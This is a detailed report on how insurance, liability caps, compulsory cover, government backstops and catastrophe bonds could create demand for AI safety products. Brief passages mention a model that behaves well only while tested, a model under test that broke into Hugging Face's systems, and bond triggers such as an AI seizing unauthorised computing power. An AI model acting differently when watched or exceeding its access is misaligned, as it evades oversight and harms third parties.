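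An inspector can see whether a building has sprinklers, and sprinklers that work this year will almost certainly work next year, because fires don't adapt to them. Cyber defences are harder to inspect, and attackers look for ways around them. AI shares both problems to some degree. Many AI failures are accidents, which should make them easier to predict than attacks, but Schwarcz and Wolff think the technology changes too fast for past insurance claims to be much of a guide. Trout replies that insurers can test an AI system cheaply by attacking it themselves, which nobody could do with a nuclear reactor. This is a good answer for the airline's booking agent, but it is less convincing for a model that might behave well only while someone is testing it.

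An insurer that can't judge a customer's safeguards may still discourage risky activity. Suppose it charges the airline 10 cents for every conversation the airline's agent handles. Doubling the number of conversations doubles the premium, so the airline has a reason to avoid using the agent where it isn't worth the risk. But monitoring software wouldn't lower the premium, so this pricing creates no demand for safety products. Trout hopes such pricing could also slow a reckless race between developers, though premiums would have to be large compared with the profits from winning.

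Liability law affects whether insurers spend their money on engineers or lawyers. Factory owners had to pay for injuries regardless of fault, so preventing accidents was the surest way to reduce what they paid. When a company is liable only if someone proves it was negligent, hiding the evidence can be cheaper. Trout wants governments to require more openness about incidents and to make liability clearer. Schwarcz and Wolff would rather have governments require audits and incident reports directly than wait for insurers to act. Both approaches would give insurers better data, and the two sides disagree more about how much insurers would add than about what governments should do.

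Among AI safety products, insurance is most likely to increase sales of tools that prevent common, insured losses and that an insurer can test, such as software that stops an agent from leaking data. It is much less likely to increase sales of tools that protect frontier model weights, because people harmed by a theft might never be able to trace the harm to the developer. Many cyber insurers also exclude attacks by foreign states, so they gain nothing by offering discounts for defences against theft by foreign intelligence agencies.

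## What AI insurers cover and require in 2026

An insurer can reward customers for buying safety products only if it knows it is covering AI and charges for that coverage. Most business insurance in 2026 probably doesn't work this way. Many older policies cover AI by accident, large insurers are getting permission to stop covering it, and a few specialists sell policies written for it.

### Silent coverage

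General liability insurance pays when a business injures somebody, damages their property or defames them. Suppose the airline's AI agent tells a passenger with a nut allergy that a meal is safe, and the passenger falls ill. If the policy doesn't mention AI, the insurer will probably have to pay, as it would if an employee had made the mistake. Lawyers call this unstated coverage "silent AI" (Lyons, 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). According to the law firm Fenwick, cyber insurance and professional liability insurance, which covers errors in a company's services, can also cover AI without mentioning it.

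Insurers mostly didn't set a price for this cover. The broker Lockton Re concluded in February 2026 that general liability insurers don't model, underwrite or price AI risks, as quoted in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. In a 2025 survey of 144 people in the Lloyd's of London market, respondents said insurers often can't tell whether a customer uses AI.

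Silent coverage helps people who are injured, but it doesn't give companies much reason to buy safety products. The airline's monitoring software costs $60,000 a year and halves a 4% chance of a $5 million data leak. If its cyber policy covers the agent silently, the premium is the same with or without the software, so the airline has little to gain by buying it. If the insurer excludes AI, the airline bears the loss itself, and the software reduces its losses by an average of $100,000 a year. Exclusions can therefore increase demand for safety products, at least among companies that could afford to pay for the damage and know that they aren't insured.

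Riedenstein (2025), in *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, argues more broadly that if insurers find AI too risky to cover, companies will have a reason to develop clear safety standards. The evidence is mainly advice from consultants and executives, such as keeping a list of AI systems and having outsiders test them for bias. It doesn't establish that companies have followed the advice.

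### The standard American exclusions

The Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk, drafts the standard forms that most American general liability insurers build on. Since January 2026, it has offered insurers three optional exclusions for generative AI (Jergler, 2026, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*).

| Form | What the insurer no longer covers |
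|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, in policies for a company's products and finished work |

The exclusions apply to harm "arising out of" generative AI. The forms define generative AI as a "machine-based learning system or model that is trained on data" and can create content or responses, including text, images, audio, video and code, according to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* from Big “I”, a trade association of insurance agents.

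The words "arising out of" may cause more trouble than the definition. Suppose a builder uses AI only to calculate how much weight a balcony can bear. If the balcony collapses because the calculation was wrong, the insurer could refuse to pay. Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, warns contractors about cases like this. The insurer would have a much weaker argument if rotten timber caused the collapse. Lyons expects disputes over how far the exclusions reach.

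Some insurers have written broader exclusions of their own. CSIS reports that W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Under that wording, an insurer might refuse a claim just because the person suing alleged that AI was involved, even if the insured company had tested its AI thoroughly.

The standard forms' definition doesn't mention AI agents, but it probably includes agents built on language models, because these act by generating text or code. ISO does not appear to have published a separate exclusion for agents, but insurers are still revising their wording. A presenter quoted in Big “I”'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* described the language in this year's filings as "shifting in real time".

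### Permission to exclude and exclusions in use

American insurers usually have to file new policy wording with state regulators. In April 2026, the news site The Information reported that regulators had approved more than 80% of large insurers' requests to exclude AI. Florida, Connecticut and Maryland approved the most, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. CSIS counts more than 60 insurers that filed for AI exclusions in 2026.

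These figures cover approvals to use the exclusion, and an insurer with approval can still leave it out of every policy it sells. AIG, for example, has obtained the option but said it has no current plans to use it. Joe Lam, who helped write the standard exclusions for Verisk, told Jergler in July that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them.

The largest published count of generative AI exclusions is of state filings, not policies. Trades Coverage, an online insurance marketplace, found 4,078 state records of these exclusions up to 31 July 2026, of which 2,369 were already in force. *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) uses the second number, but its headline describes filings as policies. An insurance group that files the same form for three subsidiaries in 40 states creates 120 records, even if it has not attached the exclusion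 to a single policy. Conversely, one record could cover thousands of policies if an insurer used the exclusion for all its customers.

Most companies will find out whether their insurance excludes AI when they renew it. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Jergler that insurers would probably adopt exclusions quickly. But McMullin also said that strict exclusions make a policy less attractive, so some insurers may cover AI for a higher premium.

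Insurers can also cover AI losses up to a much lower limit than other losses. For example, a $10 million cyber policy might pay at most $500,000 for losses involving AI. A low limit leaves insurers little room to discount premiums for companies that use safeguards.

Many companies have lost cover for AI without knowing it, according to the insurance specialist Erin Kenneally, interviewed in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026). *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) similarly warns insurance brokers that most of their clients haven't checked whether they are covered. Kenneally's company sells evidence about AI risks to insurers, so it benefits from concern about the problem. But if Kenneally is right, exclusions will do little for safety in the short term, because a company that wrongly believes it is insured won't buy extra protection.

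Companies that do notice may struggle to replace the lost coverage. In August 2026, Rosanes reported that no "admitted" product, meaning one from a state-licensed insurer, filled the gap. Companies could still look to specialist insurers outside that system. By contrast, when ISO dealt with cyber risk in the same standard policies, businesses could already buy separate cyber insurance.

Marsh, a large insurance broker, has argued against broad exclusions. Its chief executive, John Doyle, said they could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Nick Studer, who runs Marsh's risk business, argued that AI often just adds to an existing risk and can't be separated from the other causes of a loss. Marsh earns money by arranging cover, so it would prefer insurers to offer more of it, but the balcony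 example seems to support Studer's argument.

### Whether AI is insurable

The Geneva Association, a research body whose members are insurance chief executives, has published the most detailed assessment of whether insurers can cover generative AI. The report, *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025), uses nine criteria that Baruch Berliner, an actuary at Swiss Re, set out in 1982.

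| Criterion | What an insurer wants | Concern about generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness | Losses that happen by chance | Without systematic testing, failures may not be random |
| Maximum possible loss | A worst case it can afford | Faulty code could disrupt many businesses |
| Average loss | Moderate claims | Fines and reputational damage can be expensive |
| Loss frequency | Enough past losses to estimate the risk | There is little data and the uses vary widely |
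| Information | Knowing roughly as much as the customer | Insurers struggle to check how a customer manages its AI |
| Premiums | A price that covers losses and that customers can afford | Uncertainty raises the price, especially for small firms |
| Coverage limits | A limit high enough to be useful | Insurers hesitate to offer high limits |
| Public policy | Cover that society accepts | AI can produce harmful or biased content |
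| Legality | Clear and settled law | Copyright, liability and AI laws are still changing |

Jia and colleagues identify maximum possible loss, average loss and unequal information as the worst problems. The CSIS paper lists the same three in one passage, but its key judgments replace average loss with loss frequency. The original report presents frequency as less of a problem, because it predicts enough losses in the medium term for insurers to learn from.

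Safety suppliers can do more to solve the problem of unequal information than any other. Jia and colleagues suggest that insurers could require independent audits, certificates and incident reports. Each requirement would bring new business to testers or software companies. But insurers would have to keep updating the requirements, and Tomo Asaka of the insurer Tokio Marine, who contributed to the report, points out that it is hard to know when to assess a model that keeps changing.

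The other two problems depend heavily on what is being insured. An insurer can limit its loss on one policy to $5 million, for example, so the greater danger is that one faulty model causes claims on thousands of policies at once. CSIS shows how widely losses vary by comparing the C$812 that a mistake by Air Canada's chatbot cost the airline with Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. The comparison exaggerates the difficulty, because no insurer has to cover both risks in the same policy or at the same price. Jia and colleagues describe their ratings as subjective and meant to start a discussion.

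Insurers also worry about lawsuits. The total number of American lawsuits involving generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, according to figures from the insurance start-up Testudo cited by CSIS. This running total started from a low base, so it was bound to rise quickly. In October 2026, Doyle said there had been "very limited claim activity to date". Claims can stay limited while lawsuits increase because many lawsuits are still in progress and some of the largest are against AI developers, not the businesses that use their models.

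CSIS also relies on a table that Jia and colleagues adapted from a 2023 analysis by the broker Aon. The table checks 14 kinds of AI loss against eight types of business insurance, and CSIS counts 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded. That count makes coverage look worse than it is, because a company needs only one of its policies to cover each kind of loss, and many policies wouldn't cover a loss even if AI weren't involved. Insurance against employment claims, for example, never pays for a collapsed balcony. The table also predates the standard exclusions, so it can't show what coverage they removed.

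### What buyers told the Geneva Association

The same report includes an online survey of 600 people who make or influence decisions about business insurance, 100 in each of China, France, Germany, Japan, Britain and the United States. More than 90% wanted cover for generative AI risks, and over two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for it. The most common concern was cybersecurity, which more than half wanted covered.

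These results probably overstate demand. The survey, conducted in February 2025, included only companies that already used generative AI and had recently bought insurance. Respondents said what they would pay but didn't have to pay it. Jia and colleagues call the willingness to pay "surprisingly high" and advise caution. In November 2026, Kenneally said that most companies still hadn't bought policies specifically for AI. That is one specialist's impression, but it is about purchases rather than stated willingness to pay.

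Over 60% of companies with more than 50 employees believed that their existing insurance covered generative AI. Many may have been right at the time, because policies that neither mentioned nor excluded AI could still cover it, which is known as silent coverage. This belief gave companies little reason to buy a separate policy, which may help explain why sales have lagged behind stated demand.

Demand was also higher among companies that used AI often or had already suffered severe failures. Jia and colleagues see a risk of adverse selection, in which the riskiest customers are the most eager to buy cover. Suppose half of an insurer's applicants have expected losses of $10,000 a year and the other half $50,000, and the insurer can't tell them apart. It must charge each at least $30,000 to break even. If the safer companies refuse to pay that, only the riskier ones remain and the premium has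 to rise to $50,000. A reliable test could keep the safer companies in the market by showing that they deserve a lower premium, so they might be willing to pay for one.

### The specialist policies

A few insurers offer explicit cover for AI. The table compares four of the best known. Its last column is a judgment based on how each product works, because good evidence would require actual prices.

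| Provider | What it covers | Evidence that can inform the decision | Could better safety lower the price? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munich Re (aiSure) | Financial losses when an AI system fails, in some policies without any lawsuit | A review by experts and the model's error rate | Yes, because the error rate affects the price |
| Armilla | Legal costs and damages when a model performs worse than it should | Some measure of how well the model should perform | Probably, if the insurer trusts the measurements |
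| AIUC | Losses caused by AI agents | Tests and audits under its AIUC-1 standard | Yes, if the price reflects the results as well as the certificate |
| Testudo | Legal liability from generative AI | Data on past lawsuits | Only if it also has evidence about the individual customer |

Munich Re's approach has the clearest connection to safety. It has assessed and insured an AI tool that screens mortgage applications, according to CSIS. Suppose a similar tool handles 100,000 applications a year and normally makes mistakes in 1% of them, and each mistake costs the lender $200. A policy could cover mistakes above that rate. If the error rate rose to 3%, the insurer would pay $400,000 for the 2,000 extra mistakes, and the lender wouldn't have to wait for anyone to sue.

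A measured error rate could create demand for a safety product, as an example with invented figures shows. If a lender has a 20% chance each year of a $400,000 loss, its insurer expects to pay $80,000 a year and, with a 30% loading, charges $104,000. Monitoring software that catches problems early might reduce the chance to 5%, which would lower the premium to $26,000. The lender would save money if the software cost less than $78,000 a year.

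Like other measures based on counting failures, this suits frequent mistakes much better than rare catastrophes.

An insurer could use Testudo's lawsuit data to see which industries and uses of AI attract the most claims. It might learn, for instance, that software for screening job applicants leads to more lawsuits than software for summarising meetings. It could then charge more to cover screening software, but this would reward an employer for avoiding the software, not for making it safer.

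Other insurers have added AI to existing policies. CFC built explicit AI cover into seven of its products in June 2026, and Beazley requires customers to answer questions about how they manage AI. Cyber insurers' experience suggests that such questions are a poor substitute for testing. AXA XL has extended its cyber insurance to risks such as tampering with training data. The extension is mainly for companies that develop their own models, so it may not help a company that only uses ChatGPT.

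Ordinary cybersecurity may not satisfy AI insurers. According to Hinton's article, Kenneally found that standard cyber controls didn't help in 92% of AI incidents. The figure depends on which incidents one counts, but the general point is plausible. A second password at login wouldn't stop an airline's AI agent from giving a passenger wrong advice about allergies. If insurers accept this, they will have to ask for different products, such as tests of an agent's answers.

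Specialist insurers will pay at most $25 million to $50 million per customer, according to CSIS. That would be plenty for the mortgage lender but small compared with the sums at stake in the lawsuits that frontier developers face.

There is still little evidence that these policies improve safety. Jia and colleagues explain that Munich Re uses error rates when setting prices, but they give no example of how much a safer customer saves. Insurers would also find it hard to show that customers with certificates or monitoring suffer fewer losses, because there have been so few claims across the market.

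### Why deployers bear most of the pressure

When an AI model causes a loss, the company using it often can't recover much from the developer. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its total liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and CSIS reports that Anthropic and other developers offer comparable terms. If an airline pays $200,000 a year for a model under these terms and a fault in it causes a $5 million data leak, the airline can recover at most $200,000 from the developer and bears the other $4.8 million unless it has insurance.

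Copyright is an important exception. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google agree to protect business customers against some claims that the companies' models infringed intellectual property. They don't offer the same protection against claims of injury, discrimination or defamation.

The caps give deployers a strong reason to buy monitoring software and tests, but they weaken the developer's reason to fix the underlying model. Suppose 100 companies like the airline use the same model, and $1 million of extra safety training would cut each company's yearly chance of a leak from 4% to 2%. The training would prevent an average of $10 million in losses a year, but under the caps it would save the developer only $400,000 in compensation. The developer would need another reason to pay for it, such as keeping its customers.

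A small company can't negotiate special terms with OpenAI, such as paying more for OpenAI to train its models more safely or accept more liability. CSIS reports that even large companies often accept terms from AI developers that they would refuse from other suppliers, because they have so few developers to choose from.

A contract between the airline and a developer doesn't normally prevent an injured passenger from suing the developer, so the caps mainly protect developers from claims by their business customers. Developers' liability to everyone else depends on what courts decide. OpenAI already faces a lawsuit from the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT.

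Liability is even less clear when an AI system harms a company that wasn't using it. In July 2026, a model under test broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A victim of such an attack might claim on its own cyber insurance, but the insurer could argue that an AI exclusion applied. If the victim sued the developer instead, it might have to prove that the developer had run the test carelessly. The developer's insurer could then dispute whether its policy covered an attack that nobody had ordered. Saini reports that experts struggle to apply traditional policy definitions to rogue agents.

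### How developers insure themselves

Frontier developers can't buy nearly enough insurance for the claims they face. In October 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had obtained cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks. That is a fifth of what Anthropic agreed to pay in its copyright settlement. The broker Aon, which arranged OpenAI's cover, said the insurance industry didn't yet have enough capacity for companies that provide AI models.

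OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered insuring themselves through a captive, an insurance company that its customer owns. A developer might put $500 million into a captive, pay it premiums and let it settle claims. This could help the developer set money aside for years with large claims. But the money is still the developer's own, so a captive doesn't make the developer better able to survive a $5 billion judgment.

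A captive also preserves the developer's existing reasons to be careful, because the developer keeps the savings if better security prevents a $100 million claim. However, the captive has no independent reason to demand safeguards its owner doesn't want. It could bring in outside scrutiny by passing some of its risk to a reinsurer, which might insist on seeing test results before covering losses above, say, $500 million.

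## Compulsory insurance, liability caps and government backstops

Frontier developers can't buy enough insurance for the lawsuits they face today, and a catastrophe could cost many times more. Governments could promise to pay part of the largest losses, limit the liability of companies that use approved safety products, or require developers to carry more insurance. Investors could take on some of the risk through catastrophe bonds. Some of these measures would create demand for safety products, while others could weaken it.

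### Why voluntary cover stops short of catastrophe

A company is judgment-proof if it couldn't pay for the harm it might cause, like the earlier start-up with only $100 million to lose. Trout points out that even a developer valued at hundreds of billions of dollars could be judgment-proof, because a catastrophe might destroy investors' confidence in it. The NotPetya cyberattack of 2017 cost about $10 billion worldwide, more than 30 times the insurance cover that OpenAI reportedly obtained.

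Insurers are reluctant too, because one faulty model could cause losses at thousands of customers at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies that use AI agents, and each has a 1% chance of losing $1 million each year. The insurer expects to pay $10 million a year. If the companies' losses are independent, the chance of more than 20 losses in a year is below 0.2%, so $20 million is almost always enough to pay the claims.

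Now suppose all 1,000 companies use the same model, which has a 1% chance each year of a fault that hits them all. The average loss is still $10 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other, so it has to hold far more in reserve. If investors charge 8% a year for money beyond the expected claims, the reserve costs about $800,000 a year when losses are independent and $79 million when they all come from one fault. The premium rises from about $10,800 per company to about $89,000, which few companies would pay to cover an average loss of $10,000.

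Most real cases lie somewhere between these extremes. The standard deviation of the average loss per customer is

σ√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

where σ is the standard deviation of one customer's loss (about $99,500 here), n is the number of customers and ρ is the correlation between their losses. With no correlation, the result is about $3,100 for 1,000 customers and $310 for 100,000. With a correlation of 0.1, it is about $31,600 for 1,000 customers and still about $31,500 for 100,000. Finding more customers no longer makes the insurer safer.

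CSIS judges that no insurer has yet priced this risk credibly. Trout sees an opportunity, because an insurer that can't spread a loss has to prevent it. In the example, a test that lowered the chance of the shared fault from 1% to 0.9% would save the insurer an average of $1 million a year. But the insurer saves this money only if it covers the fault, and an insurer with a choice would probably exclude it.

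### Two kinds of insurance mandate

A government could make the cover compulsory. Trout compares a broad, shallow mandate with a narrow, deep one and strongly prefers the second.

| | Broad, shallow mandate | Narrow, deep mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to buy | Many developers and deployers | A few frontier developers |
| Harms covered | A wide range, including small and frequent accidents | Named catastrophes, such as the failure of critical infrastructure |
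| Minimum cover | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
| Exclusions | Insurers can add many | Insurers can't exclude the named catastrophes |
| Captives | Allowed | Not allowed |
| Likely insurers | Several competing companies | One specialist |

Under the shallow mandate, Trout expects insurers to compete for customers and wait to learn about the risk from claims. The largest AI companies would use captives, so no outsider would examine them. Deployers might buy more tests and monitoring software if insurers made those a condition of cover, but they already have good reasons to prevent many of these losses.

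The size of the policy matters more for catastrophes. In the earlier example, the premium savings covered the safeguard's $3 million cost only if the policy limit was at least about $231 million. The shallow mandate's $100 million limit is well below that. A $2 billion policy would cover the whole $1 billion loss, so the safeguard would lower the premium by $13 million a year. The deep mandate could therefore create demand for expensive products that the shallow one wouldn't, including protection for model weights, as long as the developer would be liable for the harm.

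Few insurers would willingly sell such a policy, and that is a bigger obstacle than its price. Insurers told Trout that cover of up to a few hundred million dollars might cost 6% to 10% of the limit each year, and Trout expects the market to fail for cover much above $500 million. At those rates, $2 billion of cover would cost $120 million to $200 million a year, less than 1% of the $30 billion in annual revenue that Anthropic reported in April.

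Trout prefers a mutual insurer owned by the developers. Suppose five developers each carry $2 billion of cover and have a 1% yearly chance of a claim that large. A research project costing $10 million a year would lower each developer's chance to 0.8%. No developer would pay for the project alone, because it would save each one only $4 million a year on average, but it would save the mutual $20 million. If the developers refused to form a mutual, the government could compel insurers to cover them through a joint pool. Trout expects the pool to charge more and spend less on prevention than a mutual would.

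*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, Trout and Kvist, 2026) adds that a mutual could review members' incidents, whereas most lawsuits end in settlements that lawyers draft without an expert investigation. But a mutual with five members can't pool much risk. A single $2 billion claim would equal 20 years of expected claims, so the members would have to provide a large reserve or promise to pay more after a disaster.

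AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* favors compulsory insurance over licensing independent verification organizations (IVOs), because an insurer, unlike an IVO, would have to pay for the harm if it misjudged a developer. Nearly every American state already requires car owners to have liability insurance.

### What lawmakers proposed in 2026

No AI insurance mandate appears to have become law or featured in a prominent bill in 2026. The Great American AI Act, a draft federal law, would require large frontier developers to publish safety plans, report incidents and undergo outside audits (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, *Frequently Asked Questions*, 2026). Congresswoman Lori Trahan has also drafted the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026).

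Compulsory insurance would do little without clear liability. The Trump administration prefers existing liability law to new safety rules, but legal experts doubt that the law is strong enough, and few precedents establish who pays when an AI agent causes harm (Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*). If courts held deployers liable, requiring developers to carry insurance would have little effect on which safety products developers bought.

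A model bill in the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) would make frontier developers liable, without proof of negligence, for catastrophes such as events that kill at least 100 people or cause $1 billion of property damage. This would remove much of the legal doubt, but the institute's summary includes no insurance requirement, so victims could win in court and still go unpaid if the developer lacked the money. To help ensure payment, Stetler's *Reinsuring AI* (2025) proposes compulsory insurance, an industry pool for recurring losses and federal reinsurance for the largest ones. The nuclear industry has used a similar arrangement for decades.

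### How nuclear insurance works

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 capped what American nuclear operators could owe the public after an accident, in order to attract private investment. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, from the federal nuclear regulator, gives the amounts as of July 2025:

| Layer | Who pays | Amount available |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | The insurers' pool, American Nuclear Insurers | $500 million per site |
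| Shared industry layer | Every reactor owner, after an accident | About $158 million per reactor, or $15 billion in total |
| Surcharge | Every reactor owner, if a court finds that the other layers may fall short | Up to $7.9 million per reactor |
| Anything more | Congress decides whether to provide disaster relief | No fixed amount |

After a $5 billion accident, the private insurers would pay $500 million. The owners of the 95 reactors in the scheme would divide the other $4.5 billion, about $47 million per reactor. The Three Mile Island accident of 1979 cost the private insurers about $71 million of the $140 million then available, so the reactor owners didn't have to contribute.

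Each plant owner has a reason to care how its rivals run their plants, because it could have to pay for their mistakes. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a similar proposal to make AI companies share the damages that one of them couldn't pay. This could lead them to monitor one another and buy safety research together. However, raising $15 billion from five developers would take $3 billion from each, or $3.75 billion from each of the other four if the one at fault had gone bankrupt. The disaster might also scare investors away from the whole industry just as these payments came due.

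American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants regularly and adjusts premiums using an engineering rating from the inspections. The discounts probably give owners little incentive, because the average premium for a site with one reactor was only $1.1 million in 2025. A rating that lowered it by 20% would save the owner $220,000 a year. The inspectors' advice and the insurer's power to set conditions may well matter more.

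A separate mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, insures damage at the plants themselves, for which the regulator requires at least $1.06 billion of cover. Trout reports that critical safety incidents have fallen more than tenfold and credits insurers with much of the decline. But after Three Mile Island, the regulator also tightened its rules and the industry set up its own inspection body, so the insurers' contribution is hard to isolate.

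The liability cap could weaken these incentives. Suppose a safeguard would remove a 0.1% yearly chance of a $100 billion accident. It would be worth $100 million a year to society, but with liability capped at $16 billion, it would save the industry and its insurers only $16 million a year in expected damages. Trout thinks a high enough cap does little harm because companies wouldn't take much more care beyond that point. This argument is more convincing for a reactor owner, who would also lose an expensive plant in an accident, than for an AI developer. If thieves used a stolen model to attack a power grid, the developer would still have its data centres and could still sell the model.

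### The terrorism backstop

Insurers paid $32.5 billion after the attacks of 11 September 2001, then restricted terrorism cover or stopped selling it. Some building projects stalled because lenders required the insurance. Congress responded in 2002 by making insurers offer terrorism cover to businesses and promising to share the largest losses.

Under the terms that Congress set in 2019, federal help begins when an attack costs the industry more than $200 million. Each insurer first pays a deductible equal to 20% of its previous year's premiums in the relevant kinds of insurance. The government then pays 80% of that insurer's further losses, and the insurer pays the rest. The law caps combined payments by insurers and the government at $100 billion a year.

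For example, an insurer with $1 billion in relevant premiums has a $200 million deductible. If an attack costs it $700 million, it pays $300 million and the government pays $400 million. The government charges nothing in advance, though it can recover some of its costs later through a surcharge on policyholders, including those who took good precautions.

CSIS wants Congress to prepare a backstop for catastrophic AI losses and introduce it in stages. This could bring insurers into a market they would otherwise avoid. But under the terrorism backstop's terms, a safeguard that lowered the yearly chance of the $700 million loss by one percentage point would save the insurer an average of $3 million a year instead of $7 million. The insurer would therefore offer a smaller discount for the safeguard than if it bore the whole loss, but a larger one than if it had excluded the risk.

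The government could avoid some of this problem by charging for the backstop according to risk. A developer whose model weights were poorly protected would then pay more for the government's share as well as the insurer's. Trout favours risk-based charges but thinks designing them would take considerable work. Officials would need to estimate the same uncertain risks that private insurers struggle with.

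Under the terrorism programme, the Treasury also describes an imaginary attack in detail each year and asks insurers to estimate what it would cost them (AI Frontiers' *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*). A similar exercise could cover a widely used AI model that begins leaking its customers' passwords. An insurer might find that 3,000 of its customers relied on that model and decide to pay for a security test. The exercise would be cheap, and useful even if Congress never agreed to a backstop.

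### Insurance to speed adoption in China

China promotes AI insurance largely to speed up AI adoption, and it issued insurance guidelines in March 2026. According to CSIS, the government has announced measures to make AI insurance for businesses more available, affordable and effective. This may lead more companies to use AI, which could create more customers for testing and monitoring. Wider use also creates more opportunities for accidents, and the effect on safety depends on what insurers require in return for cover.

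Subsidising premiums makes insurance more affordable but can weaken demand for safeguards. In the earlier airline example, monitoring software costing $60,000 a year lowered the premium from $260,000 to $130,000. If a government paid 60% of any premium, the airline would save $52,000 instead of $130,000, which is less than the software costs. A government could instead pay a fixed amount towards insurance, so that the airline kept the whole saving.

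### Liability protection for approved products

After the September 11 attacks, some companies were afraid to sell security products because a single failure could lead to ruinous lawsuits. Congress passed the SAFETY Act in 2002 to encourage a market in anti-terrorism technology. The act protects sellers and their customers from some lawsuits if the Department of Homeland Security has approved the product.

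The seller applies with evidence of how the product works, its safety record and the insurance available. Officials and outside experts assess whether the product is useful and effective, whether it is ready to deploy, and whether the seller would probably withhold it without protection. A successful product receives "designation", which caps the seller's liability after a terrorist attack at the amount of insurance the department requires. The department can't require more than the seller can buy on reasonable terms and without unreasonably distorting the product's price. Under the department's rules, victims can sue only the seller for the product's failure, so the seller's customers are protected too.

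A seller can also apply for "certification". The department then checks that the product performs as intended, meets its specifications and is safe to use. If the product is certified, the seller is presumed not to be liable at all, unless it deceived the department. More limited protection covers products that still need field testing.

The department has approved many hundreds of products and services, including the National Football League's stadium security guidelines and software from the cybersecurity company FireEye. These approvals show that sellers value the protection, but not how many of the products would never have been offered without it. It is also unclear how well the protection would hold up in court. After a gunman fired from an MGM hotel in Las Vegas and killed dozens of concertgoers in 2017, MGM argued that the Act barred victims' claims because the concert's security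 firm had an approval. MGM settled for up to $800 million before any court ruled on the argument.

CSIS suggests a similar scheme for AI. A developer would get the legal protection only by buying an approved product, which could create direct demand for such products. Suppose a developer has a 0.5% yearly chance of owing $1 billion because thieves steal its model weights. If buying an approved enclosure removed this liability, the developer would save an average of $5 million a year even if the enclosure stopped no thieves. The approval test would therefore have to be demanding, and the government would need to repeat it as attackers improved. A developer with legal protection might also stop paying for other defences.

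In April 2026 OpenAI supported an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would shield developers from lawsuits over catastrophic harm if they hadn't acted intentionally or recklessly and had published safety reports (Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026)). Anthropic opposed it, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability*. The bill's conditions are easier to meet than the SAFETY Act's approval and insurance requirements, and they would create much less demand because a developer can write a report without buying anything from an outside supplier.

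### Catastrophe bonds for AI

Catastrophe bonds raise money from investors instead of insurance companies. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes adapting these bonds, which already cover hurricanes and earthquakes, to AI. Suppose investors put $400 million into a separate company, which keeps it in safe assets. AI developers pay the investors 12% of that sum, or $48 million, each year. If a defined disaster occurs, some or all of the $400 million goes towards compensation and the investors lose it. Otherwise, they get their money back when the bond ends.

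The bond's contract has to define what counts as a disaster. Paying only after a court awards damages would be accurate but slow. Paying after a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining unauthorised control of a set amount of computing power, would be faster, but the event might cause little harm. The bond could also pay when AI losses across the industry passed a set total, although careful developers would then share the cost of a rival's failure. The article suggests combining the first two, so that a measurable event moves the money into escrow and a court then decides whether to release it.

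To encourage safety, each developer's payments would depend on an independent index of its safeguards. A developer with $100 million of cover would save $4 million a year if a better score lowered its rate from 14% to 10%. It could spend the savings on audits, monitoring and better security, but if the index measured these poorly, it might instead buy whatever raised its score most cheaply.

AI Frontiers estimates that five developers paying $10 million each could support bonds worth $350 million to $500 million. This assumes that investors expect to lose 2% of their money a year and demand payments of 10% to 14%. Investors may demand more, because an AI disaster could also lower the value of their technology shares. Even $500 million would cover a twentieth of a loss the size of NotPetya. The article suggests that a failure to sell the bonds would signal high risk, but investors might also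 decline to buy them because they couldn't understand the trigger.

### Can anyone price the risk?

Suppose experts think the yearly chance of a $2 billion claim is between 0.1% and 5%. The average yearly loss is then between $2 million and $100 million. A $10 million safeguard that halved the risk would save $50 million a year at the high estimate but only $1 million at the low one. Insurers who picked the wrong estimate could demand wasteful precautions or fail to pay for useful ones.

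Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that insurers will do well enough to make AI safer. Trout argues that insurers can price a disaster reasonably well if they know they are covering it. In the 1970s, nuclear insurers estimated one serious incident for every 400 years of a reactor's operation, while a government report estimated one for every 20,000 years. According to Trout, the insurers were much closer, although accidents were so rare that this is limited evidence. Insurers priced terrorism risk badly before 2001 because they hadn't seriously considered an attack on the scale of September 11.

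Nuclear insurers also covered a small number of similar reactors that changed slowly, unlike AI models. If an insurance mandate required a new assessment for each model that was much more capable than earlier ones, testers would have regular work even if premiums remained rough guesses.

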